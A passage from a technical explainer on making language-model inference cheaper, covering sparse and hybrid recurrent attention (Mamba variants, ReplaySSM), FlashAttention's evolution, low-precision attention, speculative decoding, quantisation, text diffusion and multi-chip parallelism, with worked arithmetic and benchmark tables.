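The effect of these savings on quality is less clear. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash and that the 4-bit cache causes only a marginal loss. But the company also changed the training data and other parts of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attention design. In *SPLASH*, Jonnalagadda, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) tested a different sparse method that reads about 5% of the older tokens. Its accuracy stayed within four percentage points of full attention on every benchmark.

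DeepSeek's open models of late 2026 therefore combine sparse attention, merged tokens and sharing between layers, but other developers may not have settled on this design. Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model of 2025, uses grouped-query attention with five query heads per group, and some other models replace attention layers with recurrent ones whose memory doesn't grow with the length of the text.

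Now that decode takes far fewer resources, prefill has become a larger concern for DeepSeek. AI agents, which call tools and read the results, take in far more text than they write. V4.1-Flash therefore computes the long-range keys and values for its upper 20 layers directly from the output of the lower 20. Most prompt tokens can then skip the upper half of the network, which nearly halves prefill arithmetic.

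## Why have recurrent models returned, and in what form?

Merging tokens shrinks the KV cache, but the cache still grows with the text. A recurrent network avoids this growth because it keeps only a state of fixed size. LSTMs lost to transformers partly because they had to process tokens one at a time during training, and partly because they recalled earlier tokens poorly. Newer recurrent designs, known as state-space models and linear attention, can process many tokens at once during training. To make up for weak recall, most large models that use these designs keep some ordinary attention layers.

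### A fixed-size state

For each token, a head computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, as in attention. Instead of storing the key and value, it adds their product to a matrix *S*, the state:

*S*ₜ = *α*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

outputₜ = *S*ₜ*q*ₜ

The product *vk*ᵀ is a matrix that contains every number in *v* multiplied by every number in *k*. The decay *α*, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token, sets how much of the old state remains. Applying the rule repeatedly gives:

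outputₜ = Σⱼ (*α*ⱼ₊₁ × … × *α*ₜ) (*k*ⱼ · *q*ₜ) *v*ⱼ

This is a weighted sum of earlier values, as in attention, except that older tokens fade and the weights don't have to add up to 1. In training, the chip can use this second form to process many tokens together. In decode, it uses the first form, which takes the same amount of work for each new token however long the text is. An LSTM has no second form because it passes its state through a nonlinear function at every step.

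*ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) calculates that each recurrent layer in Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-weight model from NVIDIA, has a state of about 4 megabytes per sequence. An attention layer's cache in the same model reaches this size after 8,192 tokens and is about 120 times as large at a million tokens.

### Mamba-1 and Mamba-2: faster training

Mamba-1, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, narrowed the gap between state-space models and transformers on language. Different parts of its state decay at different rates. Training uses a parallel scan, which combines the results of neighbouring tokens in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so that 1,000 tokens take about ten rounds. But the scan multiplies individual numbers rather than matrices, so it leaves the chip's matrix units idle.

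Memory traffic was also a problem, though software can solve most of it. *Campaign Diagrams* (Odemuyiwa, Owens and colleagues, 2026) models Mamba-1 on a TPU-like chip processing 64 texts of 16,384 tokens. If each of a layer's 24 operations writes its result to main memory, the state update is memory-bound and dominates the running time. Keeping intermediate results on the chip and overlapping some operations made the modelled layer about 4.4 times as fast, and several operations became compute-bound.

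In Mamba-2 (2024), Dao and Gu gave each head a single decay rate, the *α* in the rule above. This lets the chip divide a text into chunks, handle each chunk with matrix products and pass the state only between chunks. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts this method at about 8*N*² FLOP per token when the state is *N* × *N* and the chunks are *N* tokens long. The token-by-token rule needs about 5*N*². Mamba-2 therefore does 60% more arithmetic in training, but nearly all of it can run on the much faster matrix units.

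The restriction made Mamba-2 less expressive. According to Lahoti and colleagues, it performs worse than Mamba-1 when both models have the same decoding cost.

### Mamba-3: better use of the chip in decode

During decoding, the chip has to fetch the state from main memory for every token and does little arithmetic on it. For an *N* × *P* state, the decay, the product *vk*ᵀ and their sum take *NP* FLOP each, and computing the output takes another 2*NP*. Reading the state at 16 bits moves 2*NP* bytes, so the arithmetic intensity is about 2.5 FLOP per byte. The H100's balance point is 295 FLOP per byte, so the layer can use less than 1% of the chip's peak compute.

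Liou and colleagues also count the traffic for writing the state back, which lowers the intensity to 1.25, or 0.63 for the 32-bit states that many models use. As with the KV cache, a larger batch doesn't raise the intensity.

Lahoti and colleagues designed Mamba-3 to use the idle arithmetic units. In Mamba-2, each token adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a head's state. Mamba-3's multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) update uses *R* columns and *R* rows, multiplying an *N* × *R* matrix by an *R* × *P* matrix. The product still has *N* × *P* numbers, so memory traffic barely increases, but the chip does up to *R* times as much arithmetic and can use its matrix units.

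With *R* = 4 and a 128 × 64 state, the paper's formula gives an intensity of 7.3 FLOP per byte, up from 2.4. This is still far below the balance point, so the extra arithmetic takes little extra time. No value of *R* would make this layer compute-bound on an H100, because the inputs also grow with *R* and the intensity levels off at about 51.

Mamba-3 can also rotate pairs of numbers in its state, while Mamba-2 can only shrink them. Rotation helps with tasks such as parity, where the model must decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. It can do this by rotating a pair of numbers 180 degrees each time it reads a one. Mamba-3 solved the task completely, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

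The table compares models with 1.5 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy is an average over seven benchmarks, and recall is the score on one test of extracting facts from documents. The last column gives the time for one decode step on an H100 with 128 sequences, a state size of 128 and 16-bit numbers. Gated DeltaNet is another recurrent design.

| Design | Perplexity | Accuracy | Recall | Decode step |
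|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.51 | 55.4% | 58.4% | not given |
| Mamba-2 | 10.47 | 55.7% | 23.7% | 0.203 ms |
| Gated DeltaNet | 10.45 | 55.8% | 28.3% | 0.257 ms |
| Mamba-3, ordinary update | 10.35 | 56.4% | 23.4% | 0.156 ms |
| Mamba-3, MIMO | 10.24 | 57.6% | 29.3% | 0.179 ms |

The MIMO update makes Mamba-3's decode step take 15% longer and raises the model's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. Mamba-3 with MIMO still decodes faster than Mamba-2, but some of that advantage may come from software, because the researchers wrote new decode code for Mamba-3 and used the existing code for Mamba-2.

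A better update also allows a smaller state. In models with 440 million weights, MIMO Mamba-3 matched the perplexity of Mamba-2 using a state half the size (64 instead of 128). Lahoti and colleagues describe this as the same quality at half the latency, but in their 16-bit timings latency fell by only about a third, from 0.203 to 0.137 ms.

MIMO slows training because the Mamba-3 layer's own calculations take about twice as long with *R* = 4. Prefill of 16,384 tokens takes 20% longer than with Mamba-2. Mamba-3 reverses the tradeoff made by Mamba-2's designers, who gave up some quality in decode for faster training.

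### Hybrid models

All the recurrent models in the table recall facts from documents at best about half as well as the transformer. A recurrent model has to select what to keep from a document before it receives a question about it. When Lahoti and colleagues used one attention layer for every five layers of ordinary Mamba-3, the recall score rose from 23.4% to 65.9%, higher than the transformer's. They expect recurrent layers to appear mainly in such hybrids.

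Several large models already have this structure:

| Model | Weights | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 120 billion | 40 (Mamba-2) | 8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 billion | 36 (Gated DeltaNet) | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 |

Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses in its Qwen models, changes what the layer writes to the state. It looks up the value that the state already returns for the new key, then adds only the difference between that value and the new one. This corrects the old information instead of adding new information on top of it.

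Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also gives each row of the state its own decay rate. This restores some of the flexibility that Mamba-2 gave up, while still letting the chip train the model in chunks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points in tests on models with 5 to 15 billion weights.

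Moonshot first used KDA in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-weight model with three KDA layers for each full-attention layer. Moonshot found that this ratio gave the best balance of efficiency and accuracy, according to *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026). Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka describes it in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. In November, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which keeps the KDA layers but uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in the other 24 layers.

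NVIDIA bases its case that hybrids are fast on a larger Nemotron with 550 billion weights. With 8,000-token prompts and 64,000-token answers, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 5.9 times the throughput of GLM-5.1, 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times that of a 397-billion-weight Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 is also a hybrid, so the smaller lead over it is consistent with recurrent layers providing much of the gain. But the models also differ in size and in how many weights they use per token, and NVIDIA ran its model on its own serving software and the others on vLLM, an open-source alternative.

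### ReplaySSM

Recurrent state can still account for most of the memory traffic when a hybrid model decodes. Nemotron-3-Super reads and writes 40 states for each token of each sequence, which moves about 335 MB. With 256 sequences, the state traffic is 86 GB per step, more than the roughly 60 GB that the model's 4-bit weights occupy. An NVIDIA B300, with 8 TB/s of bandwidth, needs almost 11 ms to move those 86 GB.

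In this model, a recurrent layer moves less data than an attention layer only on texts longer than about 16,000 tokens. The model has five recurrent layers for each attention layer, so the recurrent layers together move more data than the attention layers on texts of up to about 82,000 tokens.

Liou and colleagues cut this traffic by not writing the state after every token. Their method, ReplaySSM, keeps an older copy of the state, called a checkpoint, and a small buffer with the decay, key and value of each later token. The chip computes each output from the checkpoint and the buffer. After 16 tokens, it adds the buffered tokens to the checkpoint and writes the result to memory.

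Over 16 tokens, both methods read the state 16 times, but the ordinary method writes it 16 times and ReplaySSM writes it once. Including the buffer, ReplaySSM cuts Nemotron-3-Super's state traffic to 58% of what the ordinary method needs. As a result, a recurrent layer starts to move less data than an attention layer at about 9,500 tokens, which is earlier than with the ordinary method. Both methods produce the same outputs apart from rounding.

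With 256 sequences, ReplaySSM made decoding 1.20 to 1.47 times as fast in four hybrid models from the Nemotron and Qwen families. With a single sequence it was 1–4% slower, because the ordinary method used far less than the full memory bandwidth.

ReplaySSM helps more with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast predictor drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. If the main model rejects some of the drafted tokens, an attention layer ignores their cache entries, but a recurrent layer has already mixed those tokens into its state, so vLLM saves a copy of the state after every drafted token. ReplaySSM instead drops the rejected tokens from the buffer. At 512 sequences, this gave 1.85 and 2.10 times the throughput of vLLM's method on the two larger models.

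Storing a recurrent state in fewer bits is riskier than doing the same to a KV cache, because rounding errors in the state carry over into later updates and can build up, whereas the error in a cache entry stays the same. When Liou and colleagues used a 4-bit checkpoint, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell by 13 percentage points on average. Keeping a 16-bit checkpoint for updating the state and using the 4-bit copy only to compute outputs reduced the loss to 2.4 points.

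Companies have adopted the method quickly. GLM-5.3-Flash, a hybrid model from the Chinese company Z.ai, runs with ReplaySSM in production, and Kimi K3 uses a similar buffer for drafted tokens.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, instead moved away from hybrids. Its MiniMax-Text-01 combined full attention with a form of linear attention, but all 62 layers of M2, released in October 2025, use full attention. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, gave quality as the main reason in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The hybrid matched full attention on the benchmarks of the time, but larger versions were clearly worse at reasoning that links several pieces of information.

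MiniMax then developed tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. Sun did not know whether those tests would still predict performance in larger models, or whether the hybrid had other, undetected weaknesses. Finding out would have taken a lot of computing power, which efficient attention is supposed to save.

Sun's other reasons concerned hardware and software. Many linear-attention designs were memory-bound even in training. Their states were sensitive to low precision, and it was unclear how to combine the designs with speculative decoding. Prefix caching, which lets a server reuse its work on the beginning of a conversation, was also difficult. The software can cut off a KV cache at any token, but it can reuse a recurrent state only at the points where it saved a copy.

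Sun expected engineers to solve these infrastructure problems, and they have made progress on several. ReplaySSM addresses precision and speculative decoding. Moonshot's Kimi team (2026) contributed a prefix caching implementation for KDA to vLLM and reports that more than 90% of the input in coding work comes from the cache.

The quality objection is harder to settle. K3 was the largest open-weight model at its release and performed well, so a hybrid can work at that scale. But K3 uses a newer update rule and different training data from MiniMax's hybrid, and we can't tell from its results whether full attention would have reasoned better. MiniMax chose sparse attention for its next model, M3, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

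## Which methods spend spare arithmetic to save data movement?

Developers who keep full attention can still speed it up by changing how the chip computes it. FlashAttention, the standard method, gives the same result as ordinary attention apart from rounding. It does more arithmetic but moves far less data. Several methods for decode also do extra arithmetic to reduce data movement, using matrix units that would otherwise be waiting for memory.

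### Attention in tiles

During training and prefill, each attention head scores every pair of tokens, which gives an *N* × *N* matrix for a text of *N* tokens. Ordinary software writes these scores to main memory, then reads them back to turn them into weights with an operation called softmax. It then writes the weights to main memory and reads them back to multiply them by the values.

At two bytes per number, this moves 8*N*² bytes. The two matrix products take 4*N*²*d* FLOP, where *d* is the length of each query, key and value, so the intensity is *d*/2. With the usual *d* of 128, that is 64 FLOP per byte, however long the text is. This is well below the balance points of the A100 (153) and the H100 (295). For one head and a text of 8,192 tokens, an H100 needs about 160 microseconds to move the scores and weights but only 35 for the arithmetic.

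*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) removed this traffic with the kind of blocking that LAPACK uses. The chip loads a tile of queries into on-chip memory, then goes through the keys and values one tile at a time (the order that later versions follow). It computes a tile of scores, uses them and discards them, so the full score matrix never reaches main memory. A tile of 256 queries uses each key and value 256 times per read, which raises the intensity to 256 FLOP per byte. The chip's shared cache can raise it further by serving other tiles that need the same keys.

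Softmax makes this harder, because each weight depends on the whole row. The weight is the exponential of the score divided by the sum of all the exponentials in the row, and the chip doesn't know that sum until it has processed the last tile. To prevent overflow, it also has to subtract the row's largest score before computing any exponential. FlashAttention therefore keeps three running results for each query: the largest score so far (*m*), the sum of exponentials (*ℓ*) and the weighted sum of values (*o*). For each new tile, the chip takes these steps:

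1. It computes the tile's scores and the new maximum, *m*′.
2. It multiplies *ℓ* and *o* by *e*^(*m* − *m*′), which adjusts the earlier results to the new maximum.
3. For each score *s*, it adds *e*^(*s* − *m*′) to *ℓ* and *e*^(*s* − *m*′) times the matching value to *o*.

After the last tile, the output is *o*/*ℓ*. Suppose a row has scores of 1 and 3 in the first tile and 5 in the second. After the first tile, *m* is 3 and *ℓ* is *e*⁻² + 1, or about 1.135. The second tile raises *m* to 5, so the chip multiplies *ℓ* by *e*⁻² and adds 1, which gives about 1.154. Computing the whole row at once gives the same sum, *e*⁻⁴ + *e*⁻² + 1.

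### Recomputation in the backward pass

The backward pass of training needs the attention weights again. Ordinary software keeps them in main memory, where they occupy 134 MB per head and layer for an 8,192-token text. FlashAttention keeps only *m* and *ℓ* for each query and recomputes the weights tile by tile from the queries and keys. This adds one matrix product to the two in the forward pass and the four that the backward pass already needs.

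Engineers already used recomputation to save memory capacity, but it usually slowed the program down. In FlashAttention it also saves time, because the chip can recompute a tile faster than it can fetch one. Dao and colleagues tested this on an A100 with a GPT-2 model and texts of 1,024 tokens. FlashAttention used 13% more FLOP than ordinary attention, but it cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the total time for the forward and backward passes from 41.7 to 7.3 ms.

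Before FlashAttention, researchers had proposed many approximations of attention that needed far fewer FLOP. Many of them ran no faster than ordinary attention because they did little to reduce memory traffic, and few came into wide use. FlashAttention would have ranked below all of them on FLOP count alone. But FLOP counts still matter for long texts. Beyond about 1,000 tokens, some of the approximations ran faster than FlashAttention.

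### A moving bottleneck

FlashAttention became widely used in both training and inference. Its developers have since rewritten it three times, and each version addresses a different bottleneck.

| Version | Chip | Bottleneck it addressed | Share of the chip's peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | main memory traffic | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | division of work | 50–73% |
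| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | units waiting for each other | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | exponentials and on-chip traffic | up to 71% |

The first version of FlashAttention still left much of an A100 idle, whereas ordinary matrix products reach 80–90% of the chip's peak. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) attributed this to how the software divided the work. The first version gave each processor a whole attention head for one text, so a model with 16 heads processing a single long text used only 16 of the A100's 108 processors. The second version also splits each head's queries between processors. With 16 heads, an 8,192-token text in blocks of 128 gives 1,024 separate pieces of work.

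Dao also cut the arithmetic outside matrix products. On an A100, each such FLOP takes 16 times as long as one on the matrix units. The chip now divides by *ℓ* once, at the end, instead of after every tile.

On the H100, FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of peak speed. The H100's matrix units can work while other units move data or compute exponentials, but FlashAttention-2 ran these steps one after another. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) has each processor handle two groups of queries. While the matrix units work on one group, the exponential units process the other, and then they swap. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 trillion FLOP/s. With further overlap, the program reached 740 trillion.

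### Exponentials on the B200

On newer chips, overlap alone is not enough. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) counted the clock cycles that one processor needs for a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys with a head size of 128. The two matrix products take 4 × 128³, or about 8.4 million, FLOP. An H100 processor performs 4,096 FLOP per cycle and a B200 processor performs 8,192, so the products take 2,048 cycles on the H100 and 1,024 on the B200. The tile also needs 128² = 16,384 exponentials, which take 1,024 cycles on both chips at 16 per cycle.

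The table extends the count to other formats and to the B300, which computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200. The B200's matrix units run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and four times as fast at 4 bits.

| Chip and format | Matrix products | Exponentials | Total without overlap | Total with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 2,048 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 2,048 |
| B200, 16-bit | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
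| B200, 8-bit | 512 | 1,024 | 1,536 | 1,024 |
| B200, 4-bit | 256 | 1,024 | 1,280 | 1,024 |
| B300, 16-bit | 1,024 | 512 | 1,536 | 1,024 |

If the exponentials and matrix products run one after the other, doubling the speed of the matrix units makes the B200 only 1.5 times as fast per cycle as the H100. If they overlap fully, the exponentials take as long as the matrix products at 16 bits, so smaller number formats bring no further gain.

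FlashAttention-4 therefore computes 10–25% of the exponentials in software while the exponential units compute the rest. The software runs on the chip's general floating-point units, with some help from its integer units, and not on the matrix units. Moving a quarter of the exponentials to software cuts the exponential units' time from 1,024 cycles to 768.

The software first rewrites each exponential as a power of 2. To compute 2^(−2.5), for example, it splits the exponent into −3 and 0.5. Multiplying by 2⁻³ only requires changing a few bits of the result. For the fraction *f*, it uses a polynomial, whose coefficients the developers give in their blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*:

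2^*f* ≈ 1 + 0.6951*f* + 0.2276*f*² + 0.0771*f*³

For *f* = 0.5, this gives 1.41409 instead of 1.41421. The error is always below 0.01%, while rounding the result to 16 bits can change it by 0.39%. Computing every exponential this way would use too many registers, the small memories that hold the numbers a processor is working on.

FlashAttention-4 also skips most of the rescaling in step 2. It rescales the earlier results only when the new maximum would change them by a factor of more than 256. The output stays correct because *o* and *ℓ* contain the same factor, which cancels in the final division.

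In the backward pass, on-chip memory traffic would take 3,328 cycles per tile. On the B200, two processors can share a matrix product, each loading half of one input. This cuts the time to the 2,688 cycles given earlier, slightly more than the matrix products need.

With these changes, FlashAttention-4 reaches up to 1,613 trillion FLOP/s, 71% of the slower B200 version's peak. At the time, it was up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's cuDNN library. NVIDIA has since added many of the same techniques to cuDNN, and recent versions perform about as well.

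*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* goes further and computes all exponentials on the general units when every token can attend to every other. Its method was 7.3% faster on average than FlashAttention-4 over 24 test cases. But language models let tokens attend only to earlier ones, and in that case its forward pass was 1.5% slower.

Software exponentials may not be useful for long. The B300 has faster exponential units, so computing exponentials in software saves less time. *FLAMIA* (Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev, 2026) found that turning off software exponentials on that chip made 8-bit attention 17–33% faster.

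### Attention in 4 bits

A 4-bit floating-point number can have only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To cover a wider range, the chip applies a shared scaling factor to each block of 16 numbers in the NVFP4 format, or 32 in MXFP4.

Rounding to 4 bits leaves so few possible results that computing an accurate exponential is mostly wasted effort. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (Hu, 2026) replaced most exponentials with a linear function that maps each score close to the right 4-bit number. This made the forward pass up to 2.13 times as fast as 16-bit attention on a GB200, about half the speedup that the matrix units' fourfold speed would suggest.

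The approximation has a relative error of about 34% on random inputs, but it affected whole models less. An image classifier kept its accuracy of 88.5% on 4,096-token inputs, although 4.5% of its answers changed. BERT's accuracy at guessing hidden words fell from 61.7% to 61.3%. Both tests used already trained models in which every token can attend to every other.

In training, however, every run in which Hu stored the attention weights and values in MXFP4 diverged, meaning the model stopped learning. Storing them in 8 bits avoided this, but a complete training step of an 8-billion-weight model was then at most 1.14 times as fast as with 16-bit attention.

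Velikonivtsev and colleagues also found 8 bits more practical than 4. They compared all-8-bit attention with a version that computes the scores in 4 bits. For four texts of 4,096 tokens on a B200, the forward pass took 0.17 ms in 8 bits and 0.21 ms with 4-bit scores. The extra softmax work probably took more time than the faster matrix product saved. Over the forward and backward passes together, the 8-bit version was 1.10 to 1.40 times as fast as the best alternative.

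After training on 100 billion tokens, models with one billion weights reached a final loss of 2.392 with 16-bit attention, 2.397 with 8-bit attention and 2.406 with 4-bit scores. Their average accuracy on five benchmarks was 58.3%, 57.4% and 58.1%, respectively. Both low-precision versions therefore lost little quality at this size, which is far below that of commercial models.

Shared scaling factors can also leak information. If several tokens share a factor, a large number in a later token changes how the chip rounds the earlier ones, which gives the model hints about the text it has to predict. In a small experiment, models trained with this leak reached a loss of 0.811 to 0.827, apparently better than 16-bit attention at 0.852. When the researchers evaluated the same models with exact attention, the loss rose to 0.888 to 0.940. They removed most of the leak by sharing each factor among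 at most 32 tokens and rounding the factor up. They also offer slower settings that remove the rest.

### Speculative decoding

Tiling helps less in decode because each sequence has only one new token, so few queries share each key. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced a way to process several tokens of one sequence together. A small draft model predicts the next *k* tokens one by one. The large model then checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than generating one token if memory is the bottleneck.

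The check preserves the large model's output probabilities. Suppose the draft model gives a token probability *q* and the large model gives it *p*. The software accepts the token if *p* is at least *q*, and otherwise accepts it with probability *p*/*q*. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the tokens for which *p* exceeds *q*, with probability proportional to *p* − *q*.

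Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. The draft model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the large model gives each 0.5. The draft model proposes A 80% of the time, and the software accepts it with probability 0.5/0.8, so A appears 50% of the time. B appears the other 50% of the time, either as an accepted draft (20%) or as a replacement for a rejected A (30%). The output therefore has the same distribution as if the large model had generated it alone.

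Each pass yields at least one token, because the large model supplies either a replacement or, if it accepts the whole draft, one further token. If it accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, the pass yields a second token with probability *a*, a third with probability *a*², and so on. The expected number is:

1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^*k* = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, this gives 3.4 tokens per pass. If each step of the draft model takes 5% as long as a step of the large model, a round takes 1.2 times as long as an ordinary step, so decode becomes 2.8 times as fast.

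Leviathan and colleagues measured a speed-up of two to three times on T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights. *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) cites acceptance rates of 0.53 to 0.82 for that model, so a rate of 0.8 is near the top of the range. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured an average acceptance rate of only 0.54 when a model with one billion weights drafted tokens for one with seven billion. At that rate, four drafted tokens yield 2.1 tokens per pass.

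The formula also assumes that every token is equally easy to guess. In the same measurements, the acceptance probability had a standard deviation of 0.45, so most tokens were either nearly certain to pass or nearly certain to fail. Software can therefore draft more tokens when the text is predictable. Leviathan and colleagues estimated that knowing exactly when to stop drafting could make the method up to 60% more effective.

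### Why the gain shrinks at large batch sizes

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so it helps less when the chip has little to spare. With *k* = 4, the large model processes five tokens to produce an average of 3.4, so each output token takes about 1.5 times as much arithmetic as in ordinary decoding. The table applies this to the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model in 8 bits on an H100, which becomes compute-bound at about 295 tokens per pass. The table leaves out the draft model and the KV cache.

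| Sequences in the batch | Tokens per second, ordinary decode | Tokens per second, four drafted tokens | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 161 | 3.4× |
| 59 | 2,820 | 9,490 | 3.4× |
| 128 | 6,130 | 9,500 | 1.6× |
| 198 | 9,480 | 9,500 | 1.0× |
| 295 | 14,100 | 9,500 | 0.7× |

With up to 59 sequences, the five tokens per sequence fit into the matrix units' idle time. Beyond about 198, rejected drafts use arithmetic that could have served other users, and speculative decoding lowers total output. An operator can shorten the drafts at busy times.

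With long texts, drafts can still help at large batch sizes if reading the KV cache is the bottleneck. Checking five drafted tokens together takes one read of a sequence's cache instead of five, and a larger batch of ordinary decode can't provide that saving. The exception is an attention design that is already near the balance point, such as latent attention.

Mixture-of-experts models gain less from speculative decoding at small batch sizes. If a model uses 8 of 256 experts per token and the selections are independent, five tokens would need about 38 different experts. The chip would then read nearly five times as many expert weights to check those five tokens as it would to process one. Neighbouring tokens probably share some experts, which would reduce the extra traffic.

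*Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculated that, at an acceptance rate of 80% and a fixed cost per token, speculative decoding would raise a commercial service's throughput by 66% for Llama 3 70B and double it for the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes speculative decoding as widely adopted.

### Multi-token prediction

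The draft can come from a small extra module instead of a separate language model. In multi-token prediction, developers train this module to predict tokens beyond the next one. The module starts from the large model's intermediate results, so it can be small and still predict accurately. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) studies a system in which such a module supplies the drafts and the large model checks them.

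DeepSeek-V3 uses this method to draft one extra token. Zhao and colleagues report that the large model accepts it 80–90% of the time and that generation is 1.8 times as fast. The formula gives nearly the same figure, 1.8 to 1.9 tokens per pass for *k* = 1. A one-token draft also wastes little arithmetic. At 85% acceptance, the large model processes two tokens for every 1.85 it keeps, so even a compute-bound chip would lose less than 10% of its output.

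### Fewer bits per weight

Quantisation stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, so less data has to move. The chip can read 4-bit weights from memory and convert them to a larger format just before multiplying. The conversion is extra work, but the chip does it while the next weights are arriving from memory.

Halving the bytes per weight nearly doubles the speed of single-user decode. The scaling factors take up some space, so a weight needs 4.5 bits in NVFP4 and 4.25 in MXFP4. The 70-billion-weight model then occupies 39 GB in NVFP4 or 37 GB in MXFP4, instead of 70 GB in 8 bits, and an H100 can read it in about 12 or 11 ms instead of 21.

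This gain also disappears at large batch sizes. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit arithmetic, the matrix units are fully busy at roughly 150 to 170 tokens per pass, and beyond 295 tokens the smaller weights save only memory capacity. To speed up a compute-bound chip, the developer must also multiply in the smaller format, as in 4-bit attention.

Quantisation and speculative decoding therefore compete for the same spare arithmetic. With 8-bit weights, checking four drafted tokens per sequence adds almost no time for up to 59 sequences, but the limit drops to around 30 with 4-bit weights.

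Quality loss depends on the format as well as the number of bits. Hu rounded the same attention weights to both 4-bit formats and found a relative error of 11% with NVFP4 and 15% with MXFP4. NVFP4 achieved the 11% error only with an additional scaling factor for the whole matrix. Without it, NVFP4 rounded so many small numbers to zero that 68% of the total attention weight was lost for texts of 1,024 tokens. Errors in a model's stored weights may behave differently, and developers can choose the scaling factors for those weights in advance.

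Low-precision weights are in wide use. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, for example, runs with 4-bit weights.

### Text diffusion models

Diffusion models, which are common in image generation, can also write text. They start with a whole block of masked or random tokens and improve all of them over several passes. Ma and Patterson list diffusion as the only current trend in inference that increases demand for arithmetic but not for memory or faster links.

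Suppose a text diffusion model writes a block of 32 tokens in eight passes. It produces four tokens for each read of the weights, slightly more than in the speculative decoding example. But every token goes through the model eight times, so the arithmetic per token is eight times that of ordinary decode, compared with 1.5 times for speculative decoding. On the H100 in the example, the full fourfold speedup would last only up to nine sequences at once, and ordinary decode would be faster beyond about 37. Text diffusion therefore suits a chip that has a lot of spare arithmetic and serves few users.

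Fewer passes would reduce the arithmetic but may harm quality, because the model would fix more tokens in each pass without conditioning them on one another. Speculative decoding avoids this problem because the large model checks every token.

Researchers have combined the two methods by using a diffusion model to draft a whole block at once. The large model still checks the draft, so the output keeps the large model's probabilities. *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026) calculates the average number of tokens produced per pass from the acceptance rate at each position. A token counts only if the large model has accepted all the tokens before it, so early positions matter most. Acceptance rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 yield 3.4 tokens per pass, while the same rates in reverse order yield 2.7.

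Text diffusion is not yet widely used in place of ordinary decoding. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5 and Llama 3 all generate text one token at a time, and speculative decoding lets operators speed up such models without retraining them.

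## How do the links between chips shape large models?

Speculative decoding and quantisation help a chip that reads a model from its own memory. The largest models don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across many chips, and the links between those chips can become the bottleneck.

Training a model takes more memory than running it. A common training method needs 16 bytes per weight, according to Wojdyla (2026) in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*. These bytes hold the weight, a more precise copy of it, its gradient (the direction in which training should change it) and two running averages. Open Athena's model with 535 billion weights therefore needs 8.6 TB, which would fill at least 44 B200s before they stored any intermediate results. Running DeepSeek-V3 still takes nine H100s to hold its 671 billion weights at 8 bits each, before adding any KV cache.

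### What crosses the links

Developers divide the work in several ways and usually combine them. In the table, *D* is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents a token between layers.

| Form of parallelism | What each chip holds | What crosses the links | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | the whole model | gradients for every weight | once per training step |
| Tensor | a part of every matrix | partial sums, *D* numbers per token | usually twice per layer |
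| Pipeline | a few consecutive layers | results, *D* numbers per token | once per boundary between chips |
| Expert | some of the experts | *D* numbers per token and selected expert | there and back in every MoE layer |

Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links. In a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, one token's activation vector takes up 16 KB at 16-bit precision. With tensor parallelism, the chips must combine partial sums of this size twice per layer, or 160 times per token. If eight chips form a pipeline instead, the vector passes from one chip to the next only seven times.

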